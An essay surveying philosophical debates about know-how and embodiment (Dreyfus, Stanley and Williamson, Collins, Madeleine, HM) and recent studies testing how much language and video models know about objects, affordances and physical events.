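If know-how is knowledge of facts, someone might have it and still be unable to act. The standard example is Pat, a ski instructor who has taught complex stunts for twenty years but has never been able to do them. Some of his students have won international medals. Barker cites a survey in which Bengson, Moffett and Wright described Pat to 190 people, and 81% said that he knows how to do the stunts but can't do them himself. A language model that coached skiers well would be in a similar position.

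Barker argues that "Pat knows how to do the stunt" is ambiguous. It can mean that Pat knows how a person could do it, or that Pat knows how he himself could do it, and Stanley and Williamson's definition requires the second. If Pat can't do the stunt because his skis are broken, he still has the ability. But if he can't do it because he has severe arthritis, there may be no way he could do it, and so nothing of the required kind for him to know. Barker concludes that know-how in the sense philosophers are debating entails ability, and that intellectualists should accept this, as Pavese already does.

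The entailment from know-how to ability doesn't hold in reverse, since Susie can annoy Joe without knowing how to. It also depends on a broad notion of ability. Many philosophers want to say that a pianist who loses both arms still knows how to play. This is consistent with the entailment only if the pianist keeps a general ability to play and has lost the circumstances for using it.

The survey shows that people readily use "knows how" for someone who can teach a skill but not perform it, and Barker's distinction explains why. A model that gave good skiing lessons would know how a person does the stunt, but that would not be enough to pass a test of skilled movement. Pat is an imperfect stand-in for such a model, because he is an accomplished skier and did not learn everything he teaches from words.

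### What an amnesic patient learned

Evidence from memory disorders bears on whether practice teaches something that facts cannot. In 1953 surgeons removed parts of both sides of a patient's brain to relieve his epilepsy. Afterward the patient, known as HM, could no longer form lasting memories of facts or events. In one experiment he traced a star while seeing it and his hand only in a mirror, which makes the hand seem to move the wrong way. He still improved over ten trials.

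In *Intellectualism and the argument from cognitive science*, Schwartz and Drayson describe how philosophers use this result against intellectualism. Psychologists distinguish declarative memory, which stores facts and events, from procedural memory, which stores motor skills. HM had lost his declarative memory but kept his procedural memory. These philosophers argue that if knowledge of facts depends on declarative memory and know-how depends on procedural memory, know-how can't be a kind of knowledge of facts.

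Stanley and the neuroscientist John Krakauer objected in 2013 that HM could not do the task on purpose until someone had told him what it was, and Pavese made a similar objection. They concluded that his skill depended partly on knowing facts. This explains how he began each trial but not why he got better. HM could not store new facts between trials, so something else must have improved. Stanley and Krakauer seem to accept that factual knowledge is only part of motor skill. Pavese instead classes the brain's motor representations as a further kind of practical representation, which needs no concepts.

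Schwartz and Drayson take no side on intellectualism, but they complain that its defenders use the findings from brain science that help their case and reinterpret those that don't. They also repeat the philosopher Jessica Brown's point that even if procedural memory stores propositions about ways of acting, these would be a different kind of knowledge from ordinary factual knowledge. For a system that learns from text, the label matters less than the fact that HM acquired this knowledge by moving a pencil.

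### What a manual can teach

Intellectualists hold that know-how is knowledge of propositions, but it does not follow that words can convey it. In *Skill*, Stanley and Williamson (2017), two leading intellectualists, imagine a brilliant neuroscientist, paralyzed from birth, who learns every proposition that an ideal neuroscience has published. They write that he can grasp the propositions that allow him to ride a bicycle only after an operation enables him to move.

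Their reason is that they define skill as a disposition to know, meaning that a skilled person tends to form the right knowledge at the moment of acting. Expert cricket batters, for example, use the motion of the bowler's arm to work out where the ball will go before the bowler releases it. This knowledge is about one particular ball at one moment, so no book could have contained it. Someone who knew only a general formula would still have to apply it to the ball in the air.

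Stanley and Williamson use the same account against Dreyfus. In their view, he showed that experts don't follow general rules, but wrongly concluded that they don't act for reasons. They think he made this mistake because he assumed that every reason must be a general rule. A reason can instead be specific to a situation, as when an archer has a reason to pull this bow a certain way in this wind. If they are right, the two sides agree that skill consists in responding to particulars that a general description leaves out, but disagree about whether responding in this way is a case of knowing facts.

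Critics of intellectualism argue that know-how, unlike factual knowledge, can't be passed on just by telling. If Mark knows that Turin is in northern Italy and tells a friend, the friend comes to know it too, but if he tells the friend how to swim, the friend still can't swim. Intellectualists reply that some ordinary factual knowledge can't be passed on by telling either. For example, an eyewitness to a murder knows what happened in a way that a prosecutor's summary can't convey.

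Manuals sometimes work. In an example by the philosopher Yuri Cath, a man who knows almost nothing about light fixtures learns how to change a bulb by reading accurate instructions. He can do this because he already knows how to reach, grip and twist. Pavese's comparison with programs explains the difference between the bulb and the bicycle. Words can teach a new combination of movements, but only if the reader has already mastered each movement. By the same reasoning, a language model might give a robot a useful sequence of steps, provided that the robot has learned to perform each step in some other way.

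### Talking like a physicist

Collins's argument grew out of debates about AI and the sociology of knowledge. Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, trace it to the mid-1990s, when Collins reviewed a book by Dreyfus and argued that a person can come to share a community's understanding through its language, without taking part in its practices. Around then, he began spending long periods with physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space. By the end of the decade he was taking part in their technical discussions, although he was not a physicist and did none of the practical work. He later called what he had acquired interactional expertise. It is the ability to converse expertly about a practice without being able to do it, and people acquire it by talking with practitioners. Collins (2004), in *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge*,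 places it between formal propositional knowledge and embodied skill.

Collins and Evans reproduce part of an argument Collins had in 2000 with Barry Barish, the director of the LIGO project, which was building two detectors four kilometers long. Collins suggested that the team needed to do more research on noise first. Barish replied that a 40-meter prototype had brought noise down to the required level, and that a detector a hundred times longer would gain the remaining factor of a hundred from its length. Collins then asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, a technique the large detectors would need to increase the light inside them. It had not, and Barish agreed that the new arrangement could bring new noise, though he considered this a technical problem rather than a fundamental one.

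Collins's question came from noticing which difference between the two machines mattered, not from repeating something he had heard. Dreyfus had argued that people learn to see what matters through involvement in a practice. Collins could see what mattered after years of talk because, in his view, a language is much more than a set of statements. Speaking it well is itself a practice, which people learn by immersion and can't fully explain.

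Collins and Evans call the strongest form of the claim the "strong interactional hypothesis". It holds that a person with only interactional expertise can, in principle, match a full practitioner in any test that involves language alone. They allow that it may be false. They also state its limit, which is that conversation can teach someone to understand a practice but not to carry it out.

Much of working life seems to depend on understanding work without being able to do it. Project managers make technical decisions about jobs they have never done, and specialists coordinate with colleagues whose work they could not take over. Dreyfus thought such understanding was inadequate. According to Collins, he insisted that a good sports coach must have played the sport at a high level.

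### Madeleine

A stronger test would be someone who learned the language of ordinary life with very little ability to take part in it. In 1985 the neurologist Oliver Sacks described such a person, Madeleine, who had been blind and severely disabled from birth and could not use her hands for simple tasks. She spoke fluently, having learned through conversation and from people who read to her. The AI researcher Douglas Lenat cited her against Dreyfus, arguing that if she could become fluent without the usual human dealings with objects, perhaps a computer could too.

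Collins agreed that Madeleine's case was evidence against Dreyfus's view, and explained her fluency by separating two claims about bodies. The social embodiment thesis is that a community's language depends on the bodies of its members. For example, English has a word for chairs because most English speakers can sit on them. The individual embodiment thesis is that each speaker needs such a body to learn the language. Collins accepted the social thesis but rejected the individual one. He imagined a lion cub, capable of conversation, growing up among people. It would learn to recognize and discuss chairs because its companions sat on them, even though its own legs were unsuited to doing so.

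The philosopher Evan Selinger thought Collins had underestimated how much of a body Madeleine had. Selinger and Mix (2004), in *On interactional expertise*, argued that Collins misunderstood embodiment. Selinger and Dreyfus pointed out that Madeleine still had a sense of front and back, among other things, so her case could not show what an entity with no body might learn. In *Interactional expertise and embodiment* (Selinger, Dreyfus and Collins, 2007), Selinger challenged Collins to explain how a disembodied entity could become fluent in any language.

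Collins conceded that his evidence did less to show that the body is irrelevant than he had thought. But he replied that the body Selinger's argument required was only a "vestigial thing", far less than Dreyfus had demanded. He wanted researchers to find out how the ability to learn from a community changes as the body becomes more minimal. Dreyfus said that both men had a point but that Collins was still neglecting the bodily engagement needed for full understanding.

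Collins later found another weakness in the case. Dogs and cats grow up surrounded by human talk, much as babies do, but never learn to converse. Madeleine could learn because she had a human brain, which had evolved together with human bodies. Her fluency therefore does not guarantee that a computer exposed to the same conversation would become fluent.

Unlike Madeleine, language models have no body at all, yet they became fluent after training on far more text than anyone could read. This answers Selinger's challenge about fluency, and it fits the social embodiment thesis, since the people who wrote the text had bodies. But it does not answer Dreyfus, because a fluent speaker may still lack what he meant by full understanding.

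### Imitation games

Collins and Evans tested interactional expertise with a version of the party game that inspired Alan Turing's test for machines. A judge from a particular group questions two hidden people, one a member of the group and one pretending to be. If judges can't tell them apart, the pretender has learned the group's language well.

They began in 2004 with color blindness and perfect pitch, the ability to name a musical note by ear. Color-blind people grow up among people who constantly talk about color, so they should be able to pass as people who see it. People without perfect pitch rarely spend much time among those who have it, so judges should catch them pretending. In *Experiments with interactional expertise* (2006), Collins, Evans and colleagues reported that, as expected, judges could not distinguish pretenders who were well immersed in a group's language from its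 members, but could pick out pretenders who were not well immersed.

In another game, Collins tried to pass as a gravitational-wave physicist. The organizers banned mathematical questions, left out personal ones and edited the answers to remove obvious signs of style. According to Nature's news story *Sociologist fools physics judges* (2006), seven of the nine judges could not decide who the physicist was, and the other two chose Collins. Collins and Evans later ran games with people who had been blind from a very early age. They expected to find the point at which their hypothesis failed, and were surprised when they did not.

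These results support the claim that people can gain a good deal of practical understanding from talk. The physics game had only one pretender and nine judges, though, and the ban on mathematics excluded much of what physicists do. Collins and Evans also acknowledge that it is hard to show that someone learned from talk alone, since people who spend time with practitioners usually also watch them work. And because the game consists only of questions and answers, a person who couldn't align a mirror or hold a tool steady could still win.

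### People born without arms

Some scientists have proposed that people understand one another's movements by silently imitating them in their own motor systems. If so, someone who has never had hands should be worse at judging what other people's hands are doing. Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2016), in *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation*, tested this with people born with absent or severely shortened arms. Across eight experiments, these participants perceived, predicted, understood and remembered arm movements as efficiently as people with typical arms, though there was some variation between individuals.

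Both groups even made the same mistakes, tending to see a moving arm slightly ahead of its real position except when the anticipated position would have been awkward for a human joint. The participants without typical arms had somehow learned the limits of typical arm joints.

These experiments provide better evidence than Madeleine's case does that people can understand an action without being able to perform it, because they measured perception directly instead of relying on fluent speech. But the participants could see, could move in other ways, and had learned by watching people for years, so their success is more relevant to what a model might learn from video than to what it could learn from text. The experiments also tested recognizing a grasp, which is a different ability from performing one.

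### What a model trained on text should be able to do

The positions make different predictions about a model that has learned only from text:

| Position | Good judgment about objects and movement | Skilled movement |
|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus | Unreliable, because no bodily experience shows the model what matters | No |
| Ryle | Possible, since giving good advice is a skill of its own | Not by learning rules or maxims |
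| Stanley and Williamson | Possible where words can express the relevant facts | Not until the system can move and grasp ways of acting practically |
| Collins | Yes, given enough immersion in what practitioners say | No |

None of the four views predicts that text alone will produce skilled movement. A language model that advised well on carrying a full mug but could not carry one would therefore refute Dreyfus's view of judgment but not the other three. If a language model with no training on movement could make an unfamiliar robot carry the mug without spilling, that would count against all four.

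Collins's expectations for machines have shifted. Collins (2008), in *Response to Selinger on Dreyfus*, predicted that no machine would pass a well-designed Turing test unless someone found a way to embed it in social life, and said that nobody knew how. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, thought language models were going through something much closer to human socialization than earlier programs had, but still lacked primary socialization, the early learning in a family through which children acquire their first language and a sense of right and wrong. He blamed this lack for the models' fluent fabrications. He suggested that future models might acquire an equivalent if they become good enough at understanding speech and recognizing objects.

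Even if a language model showed good judgment, it would be unclear what kind of knowledge produced it. The philosopher Céline Budding argues in *What do large language models know?* (2025) that language models can have tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defines it. For Davies, a system tacitly knows a rule if a common internal cause explains all the cases in which it conforms to the rule. A lookup table that stored a separate answer about each kind of cup would not qualify, but a network that produced all its answers about cups through a single mechanism might. Although Davies thought that neural networks could not meet this condition, Budding argues that the architecture of language models allows them to. Such knowledge goes beyond memorized sentences, but it differs from a cyclist's tacit knowledge because it governs the model's output of words.

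In *From task structures to world models* (2024), the cognitive scientist Ilker Yildirim and the philosopher L. A. Paul credit language models with "instrumental knowledge", which a model gains by learning to predict the next word. People also have "worldly knowledge", which Yildirim and Paul tie to structured internal models of how things in the world are and behave. They think language models could recover some worldly knowledge to the extent that it helps with their task. Experiments could test how much they recover. A model that has learned how liquids and containers behave should correctly answer questions about a strangely shaped cup that nobody has written about, while one that has learned only how people usually write about cups should get them wrong.

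## What do language models know about objects and bodies?

Without a robot, researchers can test a language model's knowledge of objects and bodies only by asking it questions. They have asked models to rate words, choose suitable tools and actions, and interpret pictures. What the results show depends on the training data. GPT-3.5, for example, learned from text alone, so its answers are evidence of what a model can learn from words. The leading models of late 2026 also learned from images, which may partly explain their successes.

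### Rating words by sense and body part

Psychologists study how people connect words with bodily experience by collecting sensorimotor norms, which are average ratings from many people. For the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated about 40,000 English words between them. They rated, from 0 to 5, how much they experience the thing named through each of six senses, including touch and sensations inside the body. They also rated how much they experience it through actions of the foot or leg, hand or arm, mouth or throat, rest of the head, and torso.

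Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, gave the same task, using 4,442 of the words, to GPT-3.5 and to GPT-4, which had also trained on images. The researchers kept getting replies that the models had no body, so they asked how much "human beings" experience each thing. For comparison, they collected ratings of qualities that don't belong to a particular sense or body part, such as how pleasant, exciting or large something is.

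They measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 if a model puts the words in the same order as people do and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

| Ratings | GPT-3.5 (text only) | GPT-4 (text and images) |
|---|---|---|
| Other qualities (median) | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Senses and body parts (median) | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Vision | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Foot or leg | 0.38 | 0.58 |

The published version, *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025), added two Google models, PaLM (text only) and Gemini (text and images). It also set a stricter standard, that a model should agree with a person as closely as another person does. The researchers found no evidence that the model fell short in 16 of 28 comparisons on non-sensorimotor qualities, 4 of 24 on the senses and 2 of 20 on body parts. All six such results on the senses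 and body parts came from GPT-4. The researchers suggest that people may write less about movements than about sights and sounds, or that concepts of movement may depend more on having a body, but the ratings can't distinguish between these explanations.

GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly in the ratings most closely related to vision in people, which suggests that training on images helped. How closely a rating is related to vision accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement, compared with 26% for the Google models. But GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in more than its image training. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a later model trained on text, performed comparably to GPT-4, so better training on text may explain part of the gain.

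Training on images doesn't guarantee humanlike ratings, either. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, a small model that accepts images, and found a correlation of −0.08 between its vision ratings and people's. After they trained it further on human ratings of English words, its correlations rose above 0.8 for 7 of the 11 senses and body parts, and its ratings of Dutch words also improved. Training on the same kind of information in a question-and-answer format helped much less.

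A model without any bodily experience can therefore learn to rate words much as people do. The ratings also contain little of what a person needs to know to carry a mug. They can show that people associate mugs with their hands, but not how hard to grip one.

### What comes to mind

Another way to study concepts is to ask what a word brings to mind. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) did this with 21 models, using abstract words such as "justice". Psychologists have found that people connect even these words with physical experiences, emotions and social situations, and that different groups do so in similar ways.

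In the first experiment, each model listed four properties or situations for each of 293 nouns. Another language model sorted the answers into four categories: sensory or motor experience, internal states and emotions, social situations, and associations with other words. The researchers then compared how often each noun drew each kind of answer from models and from people. The best model correlated with people at about 0.38 on average, while the researchers estimated that two groups of people would correlate at 0.97. In a second experiment with 235 abstract words, the corresponding figures were 0.37 and 0.92. Larger models did no better, and the models resembled one another more than they resembled people.

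The models gave more word associations than people did, and fewer emotions and internal states. They mentioned sensory and motor experiences about as often as people, but for different words. The results barely changed when two of the researchers sorted some of the answers by hand.

The gap was much smaller when the researchers asked for ratings. On 751 nouns and 14 qualities, including touch, movement and emotion, the best model reached 0.76 against an estimated human ceiling of 0.87. Models seem to have much of the relevant information, but when they answer freely, they don't use it as people do.

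Chlapanis and colleagues looked for this information inside two versions of Google's Gemma 3 using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers wrote sentences that ended just before a chosen noun and recorded which features were active at that point. They then checked whether the activity of these features correlated with human ratings of other words. For most qualities, the best feature's correlation was 0.6 to 0.8.

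The researchers also forced some of these features to stay highly active. Keeping the movement feature active raised the share of sensory and motor answers by 4.7 percentage points, which suggests that the feature influences what the model writes. However, the features also responded to unrelated words, both models came from one family, and picking the best match from many candidates may have inflated the correlations. The evidence suggests that these models contain some information about bodily experience, but not that they simulate movements internally, as some psychologists think people do.

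### Fanning a fire with a map

Psychologists tested whether people can recognize affordances from a sentence before today's language models existed. *Embodied Language Grounding with 3D Visual Feature Representations* (2019) describes one such experiment by Glenberg and Robertson. People easily judged that a man could protect his face from the wind with a newspaper but not with a matchbox. Few of them would have read about anyone doing either, so they probably relied on what they knew about the two objects.

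Arthur Glenberg and Cameron Jones later used similar sentences to test three early language models, BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-3. One pair tested whether the models found it more plausible for a person to fan a fire with a map or with a rock. All three models did poorly on such tasks, according to *Embodied, Situated, and Grounded Intelligence* (2022), a workshop report. Language models do learn many ordinary affordances, which *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) attributes mostly to people writing about them. People write about sitting on chairs far more often than they probably do about fanning fires with maps.

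GPT-4 did better but was sensitive to wording. In 2023 Yildirim and Paul asked whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball, and GPT-4 correctly chose the ball on the box in all ten attempts. When they replaced "ball" and "box" with "sphere" and "cube", it answered wrongly in eight of ten, although the physics is the same. It may have been comparing how familiar the phrases were instead of working out which object would roll.

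### Walking to the car wash

A question that spread on social media in February 2026 shows how hard it is to interpret even a correct answer. Someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 meters away and asks whether to walk or drive. They should drive, because the car has to be there. All four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking.

If another model answers "drive", it may have taken into account that washing a car requires the car. But it could also give that answer if "car wash" often appears near "drive" in its training text, or if it has learned that driving is usually the safer recommendation.

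*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates these explanations by changing the errand. The person now wants to buy a gift card at the car wash, so the car can stay at home. A model that tracks where the car must be should switch to "walk", while one that associates car washes with driving should still answer "drive", because the question still mentions a car wash.

The researchers call the difference between the two cases selectivity:

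*S* = *p*(drive | washing the car) − *p*(drive | buying a gift card)

A model that always recommends driving answers the original question correctly every time but has a selectivity of 1 − 1 = 0. A single pair could still give a misleading result if a model happened to associate gift cards with walking, so the team wrote 100 pairs about different errands and had people check them. In each pair, a small edit, such as changing a couch to a lamp, reverses the sensible choice.

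They tested ten models on these pairs. The table shows how likely four of them were to choose the more demanding action, such as driving, when the situation required it and when it didn't. The selectivity figures come from unrounded probabilities.

| | Required | Not required | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
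| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement, but it often acted as if there were one when there wasn't. The best model was about as selective as people, although the human score is somewhat inflated because the researchers had kept only pairs on which people largely agreed. These results are much better than the early models' struggles with maps and rocks would suggest. The models still had trouble when an object had to be at the destination, as in the car wash question, choosing the right action in 73% of those cases, compared with 92% to 100% for other kinds of requirement.

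Li and colleagues tested seven models whose exact probabilities they could read, varying the distance to the car wash from 10 meters to 100 kilometers. They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. A model that understood that the car has to be at the car wash would recommend driving there at any distance. Instead, the preference for walking declined with distance in much the same way for both trips, though it was weaker for the car wash. Six of the seven models switched from walking to driving for the trip to the car wash at a distance somewhere between 200 meters and 3 kilometers.

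These models weighed the need for the car against the short walk, when that need should have settled the question. This resembles Dreyfus's problem of relevance, since the models have to recognize which fact matters most. But DeepSeek V4 Pro's score shows that a system without a body can often recognize it, at least when choosing between only two actions.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

A robot or an adviser that people rely on has to be right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently 18 models answer questions that people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front are not steaming.

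The 544 questions form 136 families of four. Each family begins with a question that at least one of five earlier models had failed and that at least three of four people had answered correctly. The other three are variants that require the same skill. In total, 228 questions use only text and 316 include an image.

The researchers ran each model six times on every question. The top five models gave the right answer on 96% to 98% of single tries. To measure consistency, the researchers estimated the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, or 16 tries in total. If a model was right on *c*ⱼ of its six runs for question *j*, the estimate for the family is

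∏ⱼ C(*c*ⱼ, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(*n*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four runs out of *n*. One wrong answer in a family's 24 runs lowers its score from 1 to C(5, 4)/C(6, 4) = 5/15, or one third. By this standard the top five models averaged 85.8%, and the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%.

These results don't show that models are less consistent than people, because nobody tested people on repeated attempts. Individuals answered the first question in each family correctly 90.8% of the time, below the top models' accuracy on a single try. The researchers selected questions that models had failed, so models would probably make fewer errors on everyday questions.

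A language model classified the wrong answers and attributed about 73% of them to errors in visual perception, although only 58% of the questions included an image. A second model attributed almost the same share to perception. The most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). Giving models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text. For Gemini 4 Carbon, more reasoning raised the consistency score by 42.4 percentage points on mathematical and rule-following questions but by only 3.1 points on visual ones.

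Models do worse when they have to work out what a scene makes possible. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) contains 522 questions about images and videos, such as whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars. People answered 93.1% correctly. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, answered 53.6% correctly, despite scoring 96.8% on *Humanity's First Exam* with one attempt per question. Its score fell to 6.6% without the images and videos, so it was not just guessing from the wording. People judge size and fit whenever they walk through a narrow gap, but these judgements accounted for 62% of models' errors on questions about affordances, the actions a scene allows.

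### From knowing to using

Even in a written answer, a model may fail to use something it knows. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 1,145 requests that depended on something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. The requests also contained numbers that could prompt a model to do a calculation. A model passed if it pointed out the problem and didn't give a plan that ignored it. The researchers had chosen the requests because they made a strong model fail, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 54.8% of the time.

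Some models identified the problem but carried on anyway. GLM-5.1 did so in 86.2% of the cases where it had identified a problem. When the researchers asked about the relevant fact in cases like these without the surrounding task, the models could often supply it. Simple instructions in the prompt greatly improved the scores, but every request contained an impossibility, so an instruction that made a model object to every request would also have raised them. Li and colleagues tested three such instructions on four models using their paired questions, and only one of the 12 combinations clearly improved selectivity.

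All of these tests measure knowledge about action. They can show that a model knows what an object is for, which requirement decides a question, or whether a gap is wide enough. That is more than Dreyfus's argument would suggest a system without a body could know, though the models are still unreliable in places. But a model could answer every question correctly and still be unable to perform the actions involved, like the ski instructor who can teach a stunt but not perform it.

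## What do models learn about objects by watching video?

People born without arms can judge other people's arm movements accurately after years of watching them, so watching seems to teach a good deal about action. It might teach machines a good deal too. Video shows cups tipping, doors swinging and balls rolling behind chairs, including details that nobody would write down, and it is far more plentiful than recordings of robots. A "world model" is a network that predicts how a scene will change, and some have learned from more than a million hours of video. They predict simple scenes quite well but often lose track of hidden objects, and they need recordings of robots before their predictions can guide a robot arm.

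### Impossible events

Psychologists cannot ask babies what they expect, so they show them events that seem to break a physical rule. If babies look longer at the impossible event than at a similar possible one, psychologists infer that it violated the babies' expectations. According to *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), studies using this method have found that infants represent hidden objects by three and a half months and notice solid things passing through each other within their first six months.

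The rules in these experiments are basic ones that anyone carrying a mug past a chair relies on. Permanence means that objects continue to exist when they are out of sight. Continuity means that they move smoothly, without jumping from place to place, and solidity means that they can't pass through one another.

Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *IntPhys 2*, adapted the method for AI, using 1,416 realistic videos that they made with a video game engine. They also tested immutability, the rule that objects keep their shape and structure. The videos come in sets of four. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path with or without a brick on it, and either changes course or continues straight. In the two physically possible videos, the ball changes course when there is a brick and goes straight when there isn't. A model therefore can't succeed by preferring one course to the other.

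### Predicting features instead of pixels

A chatbot can say whether a video looks possible, but a network that only predicts video needs another kind of test. Meta's V-JEPA models are the best-known example of such networks. The name stands for "video joint-embedding predictive architecture". Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe how the second version learns:

1. The researchers divide a clip into small blocks, each 16 by 16 pixels and two frames long, and remove some of them.
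2. A network called the encoder converts the remaining blocks into features, which are lists of numbers that describe what the blocks show.
3. Another network, the predictor, receives these features and the positions of the missing blocks. It predicts the features of the missing blocks.
4. A slowly changing copy of the encoder processes the complete clip and supplies the correct features for comparison.
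5. Training adjusts the encoder and the predictor to reduce the difference.

The quantity that training reduces, called the loss, is

*L* = ‖*P*(*m*, *E*(*x*)) − *Ē*(*y*)‖₁

Here *y* is the complete clip, *x* is the clip with blocks removed, and *m* marks where the missing blocks were. *E* is the encoder, *P* is the predictor and *Ē* is the slowly changing copy. The bars stand for the sum of the differences between predicted and correct numbers, ignoring their signs, over the missing blocks only. Training cannot adjust *Ē* directly. If it could, the system might bring the loss to zero without learning anything, by giving every block the same features.

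Most video generators learn to produce pixels, so they have to place every leaf on a tree, although nobody could predict exactly where each leaf will be. Assran and colleagues argue that predicting features instead lets a network ignore such details and concentrate on what is predictable, such as the path of a moving object.

In a violation-of-expectation test, a predictive model predicts part of a video from the earlier or surrounding frames. Researchers treat the difference between its prediction and the actual video as the model's "surprise". The model passes if this error is larger for the impossible video than for the possible one.

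On IntPhys, an older and simpler set of videos where guessing would score 50%, the original V-JEPA scored 98.3% and V-JEPA 2 scored 87.2%. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, scored 59.4%. But Nvidia's video generator Cosmos scored 85.4%, so a model can do well on this test without V-JEPA's method.

On the main part of IntPhys 2, V-JEPA 2 scored 57.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which answered questions about the videos in words, scored 55.6%. People scored 96.4%. The models' scores are inflated because Bordes and colleagues tried many settings for most models and reported the best. They suggest that memory is part of the problem, because the new videos hide objects for longer. They tested models from 2025, and stronger ones have appeared since.

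### What happens to a hidden ball

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, tested whether V-JEPA 2 had learned object permanence, as a high score on the older test might suggest. They examined what the model predicts for the place where a hidden object should be. In their simple animations, a ball moves along a row at constant speed. From a certain moment on, they removed the ball's path from the model's input and had the predictor fill it in. They compared the predicted features with those of two complete videos, one in which the ball continues and one in which it vanishes.

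In the first quarter of a second, one version of V-JEPA 2 made predictions that were closer to the video with the ball than to the one without it in 92% of scenes. In the next quarter of a second, that share fell to zero. The ball also disappeared almost immediately from the predictions of the larger and smaller versions. When the ball had stopped before it was hidden, it remained in the three versions' predictions in 13% to 41% of scenes on average. Copying the last visible frame would have kept it in about 97%.

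The encoder's features did contain information about the ball. Xie and Alanwar trained a simple classifier to detect the ball from these features, and it always succeeded when the ball was visible. When a box closed over the ball and moved away, the features of the box still revealed what was inside in at least 91% of cases. The same classifier found the ball in the predictor's output in only 2% of scenes half a second after the box had closed, and in none after that. The predictor was therefore failing to use information it had. The encoder's results don't show that it could remember the ball over a longer period, though, because it processes all the visible frames of a clip together.

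The weakness depends partly on how researchers test and train the model. When Xie and Alanwar also hid 90% of the rest of the scene, as in V-JEPA 2's original training, one version kept the moving ball for 1.1 seconds. After brief extra training on animated containers, the predictor kept a ball inside a moving box in every test scene, up from at most 5% before.

The extra training also raised the model's score on the older IntPhys test from 84.2% to 93.3%, but training on similar animations without containers raised it just as much, and so did training on animations in which nothing moved. A good score on such a test is therefore weak evidence that a model keeps track of hidden objects.

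Cosmos had a related problem. It predicted that a ball would still be in a box if the box had stayed still, but not if the box had moved. People expect a container's contents to move with it, as when they carry a cup with a lid.

### Balls that pass through barriers

Researchers can also test what video generators have learned by having them continue a scene. Zhang and colleagues gave 14 generators the first half of an animation and a written prompt, and asked for the rest. One animation shows a ball rolling toward a barrier with a hole half as wide as the ball. The ball should stop at the barrier, but it went through in the videos from Seedance 2.5, MiniMax H3 and Wan 3.0 Prime. The researchers describe this as the most common failure they saw. In another scene, a ball lies under one of three cups on a turntable. Seedance 2.5 rotated the turntable correctly but then revealed the ball under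 the wrong cup.

Twenty people compared pairs of these videos without knowing which model had made them. Wan 3.0 Prime and MiniMax H3 tied for first, even though each had produced a video in which the ball passed through the barrier. The ranking measures only people's preferences, and the study doesn't report how often each model's videos broke a physical rule.

The team also trained a version of Cosmos on 1.5 million animations of hidden and colliding objects. This version came third overall and showed the ball stopping at the barrier. It ranked first on stationary objects hidden by a moving screen, but fifth on barriers and eighth on collisions. It apparently learned more about objects persisting out of sight than about what happens when they touch.

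A video can also look right but be wrong by an amount that matters to a robot. In *WorldBench*, Upadhyay, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured such errors by tracking objects in generated videos. In one part of the study, they compared the area each object occupied with the area it should have occupied, scoring 1 for perfect overlap and 0 for none. On real scenes, the best of five Cosmos models averaged 0.75 for objects supporting one another, 0.38 for falling and bouncing, 0.35 for object permanence and 0.16 for objects moving toward or away from the camera. People's ratings of the motion agreed closely with these scores.

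In the other part, the researchers calculated physical quantities from the motion. They filmed objects falling in front of a checkerboard, which let them convert image positions into distances, and fitted a curve to each fall. Real videos gave a gravitational acceleration of 9.78 meters per second squared, close to the true 9.81. Videos from the smaller Cosmos-2 model averaged 8.9, with a spread of 4.8 in either direction, and those from the later Cosmos 2.5 averaged 4.8. Objects in the generated videos usually followed realistic paths but moved at the wrong speed.

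Most models also had trouble distinguishing liquids. When a steel ball sank through glycerine, corn syrup or honey, its speed barely reflected which liquid was thicker. The models did better with friction, and usually made a block slide less easily on rubber than on plastic. Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that they rely more on what commonly happens in their training videos than on physical laws.

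### Choosing actions by their predicted results

Internet video shows what happens but not how a robot's motors would have to move to make it happen. To connect the two, Assran and colleagues used just under 62 hours of video of a robot arm that people drove by remote control. The recordings included failures, and the researchers didn't label the tasks or mark which attempts had succeeded. They left V-JEPA 2's encoder unchanged and trained a new predictor, which takes the features of the current image, the gripper's position and a proposed movement, and predicts the features of the image a quarter of a second later.

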